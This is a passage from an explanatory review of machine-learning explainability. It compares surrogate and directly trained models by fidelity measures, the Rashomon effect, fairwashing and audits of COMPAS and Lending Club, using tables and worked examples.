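- Complexity and sparseness, two ways of measuring whether a few features receive most of the credit.

The table shows how often each measure gave the intact explanation the better score. Random guessing would give 50%. The noise is relative to each curve's variation.

| Measure | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Shuffled |
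|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| R squared of rebuilt predictions | 93.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.4% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.8% | 28.3% |

Infidelity is meant to detect unfaithful explanations. It detects noise but usually gives the shuffled explanation a better score than the real one, which is a serious failure. Selbæk and Hammer attribute this to the measure's dependence on the size of the contributions, which shuffling preserves.

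The damaged version scored better on complexity and sparseness at every level, probably because noise exaggerates a few features, which concentrates the credit on them. Both measures are reasonable ways to describe how concise an explanation is, but they were not designed to detect errors, so a better value is not a sign of a better explanation.

Max-sensitivity did well, but this doesn't show that it measures faithfulness. An explanation that listed the same contributions for everyone would get a perfect score, because it would never change. Two measures can also both give a ruined explanation a poor score and still rank SHAP and ALE differently. When Selbæk and Hammer used max-sensitivity and R squared to rank the four undamaged methods, the average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.035. Even faithfulness correlation had a rank correlation of only 0.45 with R squared.

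Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that the test suits their own measure, because it damages the same curves that their predictor uses. Their measure's result is still statistically indistinguishable from that of faithfulness correlation, and they don't claim that their measure is better.

Deletion measures, another common family, remove features in the order of importance given by the explanation and reward a rapid fall in the prediction. Removing a feature means replacing it with a baseline value, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Suppose a risk score is debt plus twice the number of late payments, and an applicant has a debt of 15 and six late payments. If the average debt is 8 and the average number of late payments is 1, replacing debt with its average lowers the score by 7, and replacing late payments lowers it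 by 10. If the baseline is zero, replacing debt lowers the score by 15, and replacing late payments lowers it by 12. An explanation that lists late payments first therefore does better than one that lists debt first when the baseline is the average, but worse when it is zero.

### Labels and probabilities

Surrogates can also rank differently when a study scores their probabilities instead of their labels. In *RCProb*, Obregon (2026) extracted rules from random forests and boosted trees on 23 datasets. These are the average results for boosted trees.

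| | RuleCOSI+ (existing method) | RCProb (new method) |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, share of labels | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Accuracy, F1 | 0.838 | 0.829 |
| Log-loss (lower is better) | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Log-loss heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. RuleCOSI+ does slightly better on labels, where the differences could be chance, but much worse on probabilities. Obregon measured log-loss against the true outcomes, not against the black box. But RuleCOSI+ also has the higher F1 against the true outcomes, so the reversal comes from using probabilities, not from the change of target.

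More than 70% of RuleCOSI+'s rules assign a probability of exactly 100%. In one test on wart-treatment data, its rules matched the black box's prediction for every test patient but had a log-loss of 4.65. RCProb's rules matched it for 94% of patients and had a log-loss of 0.48. Both methods produced a rule predicting success for patients aged 50 or under who were treated within about eight months. RuleCOSI+ put the probability of success at 100% and RCProb at 95.6%, and treatment succeeded for six of the seven test patients the rule covered. A doctor deciding when to seek a second opinion would find RCProb's rules more useful, despite their lower fidelity.

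Obregon trained an ordinary decision tree on the true outcomes and writes that fidelity does not apply to it, but the paper's supplementary tables rank the tree's fidelity along with that of the four extraction methods. The main text hardly discusses this comparison.

| Average rank for fidelity (1 is best) | Random forests | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 2.30 | 1.52 |
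| Tree trained on outcomes | 2.43 | 2.30 |
| inTrees | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| DefragTrees | 4.65 | 4.96 |

The directly trained tree matched the black boxes about as well as RCProb did and ranked well ahead of inTrees and DefragTrees. This is some of the better evidence that a directly trained model can compete on fidelity, because it covers 23 real datasets and every method used the same training cases. The evidence is limited by the tree's length, averaging 215 conditions across all its branches, compared with 112 for RCProb's rules from random forests and 72 for those from boosted trees. It is also limited because the extraction methods are not pure surrogates. RuleCOSI+, for example, takes its candidate rules from the black box but calculates their probabilities from the true outcomes.

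### Test inputs

Fidelity depends on the cases chosen to measure it. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) formally defines it relative to a set of examples or a distribution of inputs.

The range of inputs used to compare explanations can reverse their ranking. For the black box $x^3 - x$ from the previous section, the best line near zero has a slope of −0.85, while the best line over the whole range has a slope of 1.40.

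| R squared | Tested from −0.5 to 0.5 | Tested from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line with slope −0.85 | 0.99 | −1.01 |
| Line with slope 1.40 | −5.97 | 0.64 |

Local explainers are harder to compare because each one generates its own artificial cases. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) concludes that no single measure of fidelity suits all of them, and scores each method on its own samples. LIME's surrogates explained 21.7% of the variance in the black box's probabilities on LIME's samples, while the paper scored its own method by the share of correct labels on different samples. Such figures describe each method separately and can't be used to rank the methods.

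### Permitted size

*CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) compared six ways of extracting rules from neural networks on eight datasets, using six measures. An ordinary decision tree had the best accuracy and fidelity, TREPAN was the most robust to small changes in the input, REFNE had the shortest rules and RxREN had the fewest. A researcher could therefore recommend any of these four, depending on the measure chosen.

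The ordinary tree had a fidelity of exactly 1.000 on every dataset. It used many more rules than CORTEX, the new method.

| Dataset | Tree: rules | Tree: fidelity | CORTEX: rules | CORTEX: fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 157 | 1.000 | 42 | 0.841 |
| Credit | 38 | 1.000 | 12 | 0.875 |
| Waveform | 175 | 1.000 | 53 | 0.888 |

A tree is very unlikely to match a neural network perfectly on new cases across 100 random splits of eight datasets, so the reported fidelity was probably measured on cases the tree had memorised.

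An empty explanation can also score well on measures of simplicity. On the mushroom dataset, REFNE produced no rules. It scored 0 for fidelity, but its average rule length was also 0, the best possible value, and its robustness was a perfect 1. TREPAN's ranking as the method with the most rules is also doubtful. On all eight datasets, its average is between 1,505 and 1,530 rules, with a standard deviation of about 885. Such similar figures for such different problems look like a running total over the 100 repetitions rather than the size of individual trees.

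Limits on size may also explain why studies disagree about inTrees. It had the best average fidelity on the classification datasets of Mairhöfer and colleagues but ranked only fourth in Obregon's comparison, where its rules for random forests had just 43 conditions in total. DefragTrees ranked last in that comparison, with about three rules per explanation. One fidelity score is not enough to tell whether a method that stops at three rules approximates the model poorly or just stopped early.

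### What a fair comparison should report

A comparison between a surrogate and a directly trained model should give the fidelity and accuracy of both, measured on the same unseen cases.

If the black box produces scores, a study should report a measure that is sensitive to their scale, such as R squared, as well as the share of matching labels. It should correct that share for chance agreement or report it separately for each class. The study should present results on real cases first, because people want those cases explained. It should report results on artificial cases separately and describe how the researchers generated those cases.

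The best way to account for an explanation's size is to test each method at several sizes. Bastani and colleagues did this for their extracted trees, which had higher fidelity than CART and born-again trees at every size they tried, so size cannot explain the result. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest a similar approach for local surrogates, such as fixing the region and the number of coefficients, then looking for the most faithful model. Counting the terms afterwards, as Liu and Yang did for their surrogates, is less effective but better than ignoring size.

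The study should also state how many real cases and how many queries each model learned from, and whether any of those cases were used to train the black box.

Researchers should choose their main measure and statistical test before seeing the results. In Obregon's study, RuleCOSI+ leads in fidelity for boosted trees. The main analysis, which corrects for 12 measures, gives this lead a p-value of 0.137, while a secondary analysis that corrects for four comparisons gives 0.047. Obregon had decided in advance which analysis would determine significance, and so did not report the lead as significant.

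Studies that compare feature contributions should report the assumptions behind them. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every such method depends on assumptions users rarely see, such as the baseline or the neighbourhood, and they propose a ten-item reporting checklist. Fidelity cannot replace this information, because *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that models with matching predictions can have different contributions.

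Any study that uses a less familiar measure should also apply it to a shuffled copy of each explanation. This takes little extra work, and a measure that gives the shuffled copy a better score should not be used to rank the originals.

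## Experiments on whether matching predictions means matching reasons

A readable model can match a black box on almost every case and still use different features, because features in real data are often correlated. On the Adult dataset, GLocalX and JRip both matched the forest's predictions in more than 90% of cases, but their rules were quite different.

### Two features that move together

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. Half have low incomes, half have low savings, and most of those with low incomes also have low savings. The black box rejects everyone with a low income, while a readable model rejects everyone with low savings.

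| | Low savings | High savings |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | 480 (both reject) | 20 (only the black box rejects) |
| High income | 20 (only the readable model rejects) | 480 (both approve) |

The models agree on 960 applicants, so fidelity is 96%, and kappa is 0.92. The two models have no feature in common, but neither score measures feature overlap.

Then the lender starts serving pensioners, many of whom have small pensions and large savings. The first 500 include 300 with low incomes and high savings, 100 who are low on both and 100 who are high on both. The readable model now matches the black box's predictions for only 200 of them, or 40%.

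An analyst who fits a surrogate to the black box's labels can avoid this mistake, because income explains all 1,000 labels and savings only 960. But the training cases must include at least one of the 40 exceptions, or the labels can't separate the two features. The chance of including none is 44% with 20 cases and below 2% with 100. An analyst who can query the black box can separate the features with one invented applicant who has a low income and high savings. More records don't help a directly trained model in the same way, because if savings are the real predictor of default, extra data only make the model more likely to use savings.

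### Internal fidelity

Internal fidelity is how closely two models' feature contributions match. Messalas, Kanellopoulos and Makris (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability with Shapley Values*, introduced a measure of it called Top j Similarity. The analyst computes SHAP contributions for the same cases in both models, takes the $j$ features with the largest contributions in each, and averages the overlap:

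$$\text{top-}j\text{ similarity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|B_i \cap M_i|}{j}$$

Here $B_i$ holds the black box's top $j$ features for case $i$, and $M_i$ holds the readable model's. In the lending example, the overlap is 0 for $j = 1$, because income gets all the weight in one model's explanation and savings gets all of it in the other's. For $j = 2$ it is 100% because there are only two features. Chance overlap is also a problem in datasets with more features. Two random rankings of seven features share 71% of their top five on average, so a study should report the chance level alongside the score.

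Other measures use the size of the contributions. *Beyond Prediction Similarity* proposes ShapGAP, the average distance between two models' SHAP contributions, and tests it on breast cancer and German credit data. Logistic regression had higher fidelity to the black box than small decision trees did, but its contributions were much further from the black box's, so the choice of surrogate depends on the measure. Some of this gap may come from units, because common software gives contributions in log-odds for logistic regression and in probabilities for random forests. A second version of ShapGAP in the paper compares only the direction of the contributions, which should reduce this problem.

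Internal fidelity can be measured without looking inside either model, because SHAP uses only predictions. Its usual version combines values from different people, such as one applicant's income with another's savings. If two models gave the same score for every possible combination, their contributions would be the same. When two models assign the same labels on a test set but have different contributions, either their scores differ on that set or their predictions differ on combinations that the set rarely contains. In the lending example, those combinations describe the pensioners. Low internal fidelity is therefore a useful warning that the models may disagree on future cases, although some of the combinations may describe people who could not exist.

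*Surrogate Fidelity* measures contributions more directly. The researchers asked 11 language models yes-or-no questions about short passages, removed one sentence at a time, and recorded how much each model's preference for "yes" changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation was 0.72 for the predictions and 0.45 for the effects of removing a sentence. The researchers didn't fit any of these models to another, so the models are closer to directly trained models than to surrogates.

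Much of the agreement on predictions came from models answering correctly. When the correct answer was held fixed, the gap between agreement on predictions and agreement on reasons almost disappeared. Among questions whose correct answer was yes, the correlations were 0.50 for predictions and 0.43 for deletion effects. Among those whose correct answer was no, they were 0.41 and 0.43.

Agreement on reasons also varied from question to question. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B, a model with downloadable weights, to identify the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, a closed model. Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time on the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. A much simpler method, picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question, succeeded 63% of the time on that same third.

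Similar predictions are some evidence of similar reasons. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) compared several models trained to imitate a simulator and found that pairs with more similar predictions tended to have more similar SHAP contributions. But even a single surrogate's explanation can change when an analyst refits it. In *$\phi$-Table* (2025), surrogates for models of California house prices and concrete strength both had moderate fidelity, but the house price coefficients were the least stable of any dataset, while the concrete strength coefficients were stable.

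### The Rashomon effect

The statistician Leo Breiman took the name "Rashomon effect" from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which four people give conflicting accounts of a crime. A Rashomon set contains every model whose loss $L$ is within a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best model's:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{f : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\}$$

Researchers usually measure loss on unseen cases, as *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) recommends. A black box and an equally accurate model trained directly on the data belong to the same set of models with similar loss, but we can't tell from this which features either one uses.

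In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often models that predict the same label rank features differently. The study trained three kinds of boosted trees, a random forest and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP feature rankings on test cases where all five predicted the same label. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

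A second experiment added neural networks and more linear models.

| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree-based and tree-based | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Network and network | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree-based | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Network and tree-based | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

This matters for both routes, because a readable model usually comes from a different family than the black box.

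Thackshanaramana argues that model family causes the disagreement, and the pattern in the table supports this, though less strongly than it appears to. The models only had to agree on the label of the case being explained, and all of them agreed on just 68.3% of test cases, so they were far from interchangeable. The study also computed SHAP differently for trees and for logistic regression. When it used LIME instead, on five datasets, the gap between same-family and mixed pairs fell from 0.261 to 0.078.

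The study's main control is also doubtful. Thackshanaramana retrained boosted trees with a different random seed and found a correlation of 1.000 between the old and new explanations. With the default settings, changing the seed has no effect in this software, so the two models were probably identical.

Explanations also depend on the amount of training data. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained well-performing models on increasingly large samples from five datasets. The models' SHAP explanations varied widely with fewer than 128 training cases and gradually converged as the samples grew. A model trained directly on data from a few dozen patients is therefore a poor guide to which features a black box uses, even if the two agree on most patients.

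*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) used simulations where the true effects were known. It found that correlated features were the main reason explanations of accurate models misdescribed the data, and that explanations were more reliable when equally accurate models agreed on them. This suggests an easy precaution, which is to train several readable models and be wary of any feature that only one of them uses.

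Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb found much less disagreement in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026). They trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on wine quality, and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the predictions responded as the explanations implied. Software testers use this approach, called metamorphic testing, when nobody knows the correct output, and here it avoids the need for a known correct explanation.

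The table gives the share of checks that failed.

| Expected result | SHAP, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, houses | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature moves the prediction more than the bottom one | 6% | 26% | 6% | 20% |
| Models with the same top feature respond in the same direction | 1% | 14% | 2% | 14% |
| Models with different top features are each more sensitive to their own | 76% | 66% | 72% | Too few pairs |
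| Features rated irrelevant have almost no effect | 33% | 28% | 30% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their ratings | 51% | 70% | 33% | 69% |

SHAP gave the models different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, and LIME did so in 3% or fewer. When the top features differed, the models' sensitivities usually did not confirm the difference. The rate of confirmation was about what random explanations would give. Some of the disagreement in other studies may therefore come from SHAP and not from the models.

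However, this study can't show whether a readable model shares a black box's reasons, because the linear models were not accurate enough to be included. All 16 models included for house prices were boosted trees, and all 27 for wine were boosted trees or forests. The low disagreement is roughly what Thackshanaramana's results for pairs of tree-based models would suggest, but a single dominant feature in each dataset might also explain it.

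### Fairwashing

When many surrogates match a black box about equally well, whoever supplies the explanation can pick the most flattering one. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how to do this systematically. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

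Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity, and unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising $\beta$ gives more weight to looking fair. The researchers tested LaundryML on random forests and chose the most faithful rule list that was at most half as unfair as the forest.

| | Black box's unfairness | Surrogate's unfairness | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
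| Adult (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 90.8% |
| Reoffending in Florida (Black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

A separate auditing tool ranked gender as the second most important feature in the Adult forest but the least important in the surrogate. Local explanations were even easier to manipulate. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at women whom the forest had rejected and whose neighbourhoods showed a gender gap. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that agreed with the rejection and treated men and women in the neighbourhood equally.

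Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the attack with more black boxes and four definitions of fairness. Logistic regressions less than half as unfair as the black box kept fidelity above 92% on Adult, 96% on bank marketing data, 81% on COMPAS and 90% on credit card defaults. Surrogates fitted without the fairness constraint had only slightly higher fidelity. The credit card result isn't very impressive, because the black boxes there had unfairness gaps of at most 0.04. COMPAS is a harder test, because the gaps there ranged from 0.14 to 0.31.

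The flattering surrogates also matched the black boxes' predictions for people they had not been fitted to. Some also matched other black boxes. One surrogate with 95% fidelity to a neural network had 93% to 95% fidelity to three other models.

Fidelity is a weak safeguard because a surrogate can erase a gender gap by changing only a few predictions. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so erasing a gap of 0.13 only requires giving a favourable prediction to an extra 13% of women, or about 4% of everyone. The surrogate could therefore show no gender gap and still have nearly 96% fidelity.

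Computing fidelity separately for each group would reveal the gap between 87% for women and 100% for men. Such a gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because surrogates built in good faith can have one too. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) found such gaps for additive models and sparse trees, even when the black box's training data contained equal numbers from each group. The minority group didn't always get the worst explanations.

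Anyone who has the black box's predictions can compute the gap from them without a surrogate, so fairwashing is mainly a danger to people who see only the explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group but tells a rejected applicant that doubling her income would have got her the loan.

### Which approach suffers more

Instead of fitting a surrogate, a lender could train many accurate models on the true outcomes and present the fairest as a description of its black box. The flattering surrogates that matched several black boxes suggest that such a model could have high fidelity to the lender's black box without being fitted to it.

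A directly trained model also can't reveal a fault that only the black box has, such as the ones Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models. In the lending example, an analyst couldn't tell from the savings rule that the black box rejects pensioners with plenty of savings. A surrogate can show this if the analyst is honest and fits it to suitable cases. The evidence on matching reasons therefore counts more heavily against directly trained models when an independent auditor wants to understand someone else's black box. If the operator supplies the explanation, a surrogate deserves little more trust than a directly trained model.

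If the organisation uses the directly trained model to make its decisions, the rules that an applicant reads are the rules that decided her case, so she doesn't need to worry about fidelity. The Rashomon effect still applies, since another equally accurate model might have rejected her for a different reason or accepted her.

### Surrogates as descriptions of behaviour

One reply is that a surrogate only has to describe what the black box predicts. In *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022) use surrogates to describe a model's predictions and errors in different subgroups, and warn that the surrogate is distinct from the black box. This use is reasonable for someone who wants to know which applicants the lender rejected last year. The savings rule describes 96% of those decisions correctly.

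The reply is less convincing when the inputs change. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same examples but different random starting points. They then checked every situation each network could reach while completing five jobs. In this task, 82 networks behaved identically, although many ranked the input features differently. Gross and colleagues then gave five of these networks more jobs.

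| Chance of finishing all jobs | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Network 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Network 4 | 100% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| Network 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An ideal driver could finish even ten jobs every time. The longer tasks probably took the number of completed jobs, which is one of the inputs, beyond the values in the training examples. Any of these networks would have described the others perfectly on the original task and badly on a longer one. The experiment doesn't show that the feature rankings could have predicted which networks would fail first, and some rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring features.

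People can also change their inputs in response to an explanation. Suppose an applicant with a low income and low savings learns from the savings rule that she should save more. She saves more for a year and applies again. The savings rule predicts approval, but the black box rejects her because her income is still low. She has moved from the largest group in the table, where the two models agree, to one of the smallest, where they always disagree.

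*Unifying VXAI* describes a version of internal fidelity that could detect this problem. It compares the changes that would reverse each model's decision, which here are a higher income for the black box and higher savings for the readable model. A lender could also test the advice before giving it by raising the savings in a copy of the applicant's file and running that copy through the black box.

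## Audits of systems in use and studies with people

A lender can run an altered file through its own black box, but an outside auditor often can't, because owners of commercial scoring systems rarely give outsiders unrestricted access. The auditor may have only a list of past cases, with each person's score and what happened afterwards, and the list may not include all of the system's inputs.

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, designed an audit for this situation that uses a surrogate and a directly trained model together.

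### How Distill-and-Compare works

The auditor fits one GA2M to the system's scores and another to the true outcomes, using the same people and the same features. The first is a surrogate and the second is a directly trained model. Because both are sums of curves, the auditor can subtract one from the other, feature by feature:

$$d_j(x_j) = s_j(x_j) - o_j(x_j)$$

Here $s_j$ is the surrogate's curve for feature $j$, and $o_j$ is the directly trained model's curve. If $d_j$ is positive at age 19, the system assigns 19-year-olds more risk than their outcomes justify. Tan and colleagues chose additive models because there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree from another.

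In the theory section, the surrogate and the directly trained model differed by $P(f-m)$, the part of the black box's error that a transparent model can represent. Distill-and-Compare estimates roughly this quantity. It needs the surrogate to show how the system scores people, and the directly trained model, which predicts who reoffends or defaults, to check whether they deserve those scores.

The two models must use the same scale for the subtraction to make sense. A score used by the Chicago police, for example, barely tracks outcomes below 350 and then rises steeply with them. Tan and colleagues transform such scores so that they are linearly related to the log-odds of the outcome. This also removes any tendency to overestimate everyone's risk, so the audit can find only errors that differ between people. To avoid mistaking noise for a difference, they refit both models on many splits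 of the data and calculate a confidence interval for each gap.

### Two systems with known inputs

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on systems whose workings they partly knew. One was a published formula for judging whether someone stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops, each with 40 recorded features, and the surrogate recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, with zero for every other feature. This was an easy test because the formula is itself additive and has no noise.

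The Chicago police score estimates the chance that someone will be involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The police released 16 features and said that the score uses eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave all 16 to both the surrogate and the directly trained model. The surrogate gave weight only to those eight, while the directly trained model also gave weight to the other eight, which include race and sex.

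An analyst who used the directly trained model to explain the Chicago score would therefore have concluded that the score depends on features it doesn't use. This is some of the clearest evidence that a surrogate can describe how a system uses features better than a directly trained model can, although Tan and colleagues don't report how closely the directly trained model matched the scores.

### What the audit found in COMPAS and Lending Club

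For COMPAS, Tan and colleagues used records of fewer than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida.

| Feature | COMPAS surrogate compared with the model of actual reoffending |
|---|---|
| Number of prior offences | About the same |
| Age 20 to 70 | About the same |
| Age 18 and 19 | Low risk in the surrogate, apparently the highest risk in the outcomes |
| Race | Too much risk for Black defendants, too little for white defendants |
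| Sex | Too much risk for women, too little for men |

A simple count supports the finding about sex. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) reports that among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years.

The finding about the youngest defendants is less certain, because only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20. Tan and colleagues also warn that the recorded outcomes may reflect past discrimination against Black people. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the gap between COMPAS scores and actual risk would be larger than the audit's estimate.

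Tan and colleagues also audited Lending Club, an online lender that publishes its risk grades, using loans from 2007 to 2011. In the outcomes, having a mortgage raised the risk of default much more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the housing crisis, than for later ones. The lender's grades showed a much smaller change. They suggest that the lender updated its model slowly. But the model trained directly on outcomes learned from defaults that had not yet happened when the lender graded the loans, so some of the gap may be unavoidable forecasting error.

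### The test for missing features

A surrogate can be misleading if the system uses information that the auditor doesn't have. Suppose COMPAS gives extra points for drug use, drug users reoffend more often, and the auditor's file doesn't record drug use. The surrogate, which predicts COMPAS scores, and a second model, which predicts reoffending, will then make larger errors for the same people. Tan and colleagues therefore test whether the two models' errors are correlated.

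For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, which suggests that the file lacks at least one important input. The intervals for the other three systems included zero or came very close to doing so. The test can't detect an input that affects the score but is unrelated to the outcome, which is a serious limitation for an auditor looking for unjustified criteria.

Fidelity gives another clue. The table shows the typical error of four kinds of surrogate, in points on each system's own scale.

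| System (range of scores) | Linear | GAM | GA2M | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (1 to 10) | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club (2 to 36) | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police (0 to 500) | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| Weapon formula (0 to 5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

COMPAS is a computer program, so a flexible model with all its inputs and enough cases should match it closely. Here even a random forest has an error of 2.0 points on the 10-point scale, which means an R squared of only about 0.5 if the scores are spread evenly from 1 to 10. More data would probably not help much, since adding 3,000 people whose outcomes were unknown reduced the error only to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1.

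These surrogates therefore leave about half of the variation in COMPAS scores unexplained. Their curves for race and age may partly reflect the effects of inputs the surrogates lack.

### ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS relied partly on a surrogate. Its reporters obtained the scores through a public records request. They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to predict whether COMPAS had rated each person medium or high risk instead of low. The features were race, sex, three age bands, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour, and whether the person reoffended within two years.

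The coefficient for Black defendants was 0.477. ProPublica reported that they were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher rating, with the other features held equal, and 77% more likely in a similar regression for COMPAS's separate violent-crime score.

The 45% relative difference applies to one kind of defendant. The published coefficients give a 17.9% chance of a higher rating for a white man aged 25 to 45 who is charged with a felony, has no prior offences and doesn't reoffend, and a 25.9% chance for a Black man of the same age and record. With ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, so the relative difference is only about 10%.

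ProPublica included reoffending as a feature so that real differences in risk would not appear as bias. But someone with a 40% risk either reoffends or doesn't, so this feature is a noisy measure of risk and controls for it only partly. Tan and colleagues instead fitted a second model to the outcomes, which separates bias from real differences in risk better because it estimates how risk varies with each feature.

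ProPublica also compared error rates, which doesn't require a surrogate. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

### The objection by Rudin, Wang and Coker

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) reproduced the result that a regression that includes race predicts COMPAS scores well, but they object to the inference that COMPAS itself depends on race.

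One of their reasons is that ProPublica's regression treats everyone from 25 to 45 as the same age. (A 2018 preprint of the paper, by Rudin, Wang and Coker, wrongly said that ProPublica assumed a straight line.) To find out how COMPAS uses age, Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors, so only age should affect them. If the formula in the company's guide were correct, the lowest scores would lie on a straight line. Instead, they fall by 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and more slowly after that.

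The median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. Both ages fall in ProPublica's middle age band, but the bent line gives them scores about 0.34 points apart. A regression that uses only the age bands may attribute this difference in scores to race.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict what remained, with and without race as a feature.

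| Method (general score) | Typical error without race | Typical error with race | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.573 | 0.562 | 1.9% |
| Random forest | 0.533 | 0.524 | 1.7% |
| Boosted trees | 0.521 | 0.506 | 2.9% |
| Support vector machine | 0.524 | 0.514 | 1.9% |

Since adding race reduces the error by only 2% to 3%, they conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

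However, small changes in average error can hide a noticeable difference between groups. About half of the people in ProPublica's sample are Black. If race were unrelated to the other features, the linear model's improvement would correspond to a gap of about 0.22 points between Black defendants and everyone else, as much as COMPAS appears to add for being four years younger. If race is correlated with the other features, the gap would be larger. This rough calculation suggests that correcting for age reduces the racial difference in scores but doesn't remove it.

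The more basic objection, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate may lack inputs that COMPAS uses. The company's questionnaire covers work, education and drug use, but Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 items in those categories. If COMPAS gives points for unemployment, and more Black defendants are unemployed, a surrogate without that item will attribute some of the points to race. Rudin and colleagues make the same criticism of Tan and colleagues' additive model.

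The two studies differ on the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' surrogate shows low scores at 18 and 19, while Rudin and colleagues' bent line keeps rising as age falls. The line is probably the better guide to how COMPAS treats age, because it is based on defendants for whom the other inputs should add nothing to the score. But it depends on assumptions about the form of COMPAS that, as Rudin and colleagues admit, only the company could verify.

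Rudin and colleagues also argue that unequal error rates do not show that a score uses race. A rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones, because the Black defendants are younger on average. The gap for COMPAS is about twice as large, and they think criminal history may account for the rest.

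### The replies

An earlier critique, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016), concluded that ProPublica's report rested on faulty statistics and did not show that COMPAS was racially biased. ProPublica defended its work that year in a technical response to Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS.

Northpointe also disputed the reconstruction by Rudin and colleagues, who quote and answer its reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020). The company called the formula in its guide an informal description and said the guide was not the place to discuss transformations of variables. Rudin and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that COMPAS transforms age, as they had guessed.

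Northpointe's other points are stronger. It said that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the general score's dependence on criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their earlier finding that this dependence was weak may therefore partly reflect the wrong input. The company also objected to the claim that COMPAS uses 137 variables. Its *Official Response to Science Advances*, published under its newer name, equivant, had already explained that most of the questionnaire concerns people's needs, not their risk. Rudin and colleagues now put the number of inputs to the violence score at 26 or fewer.

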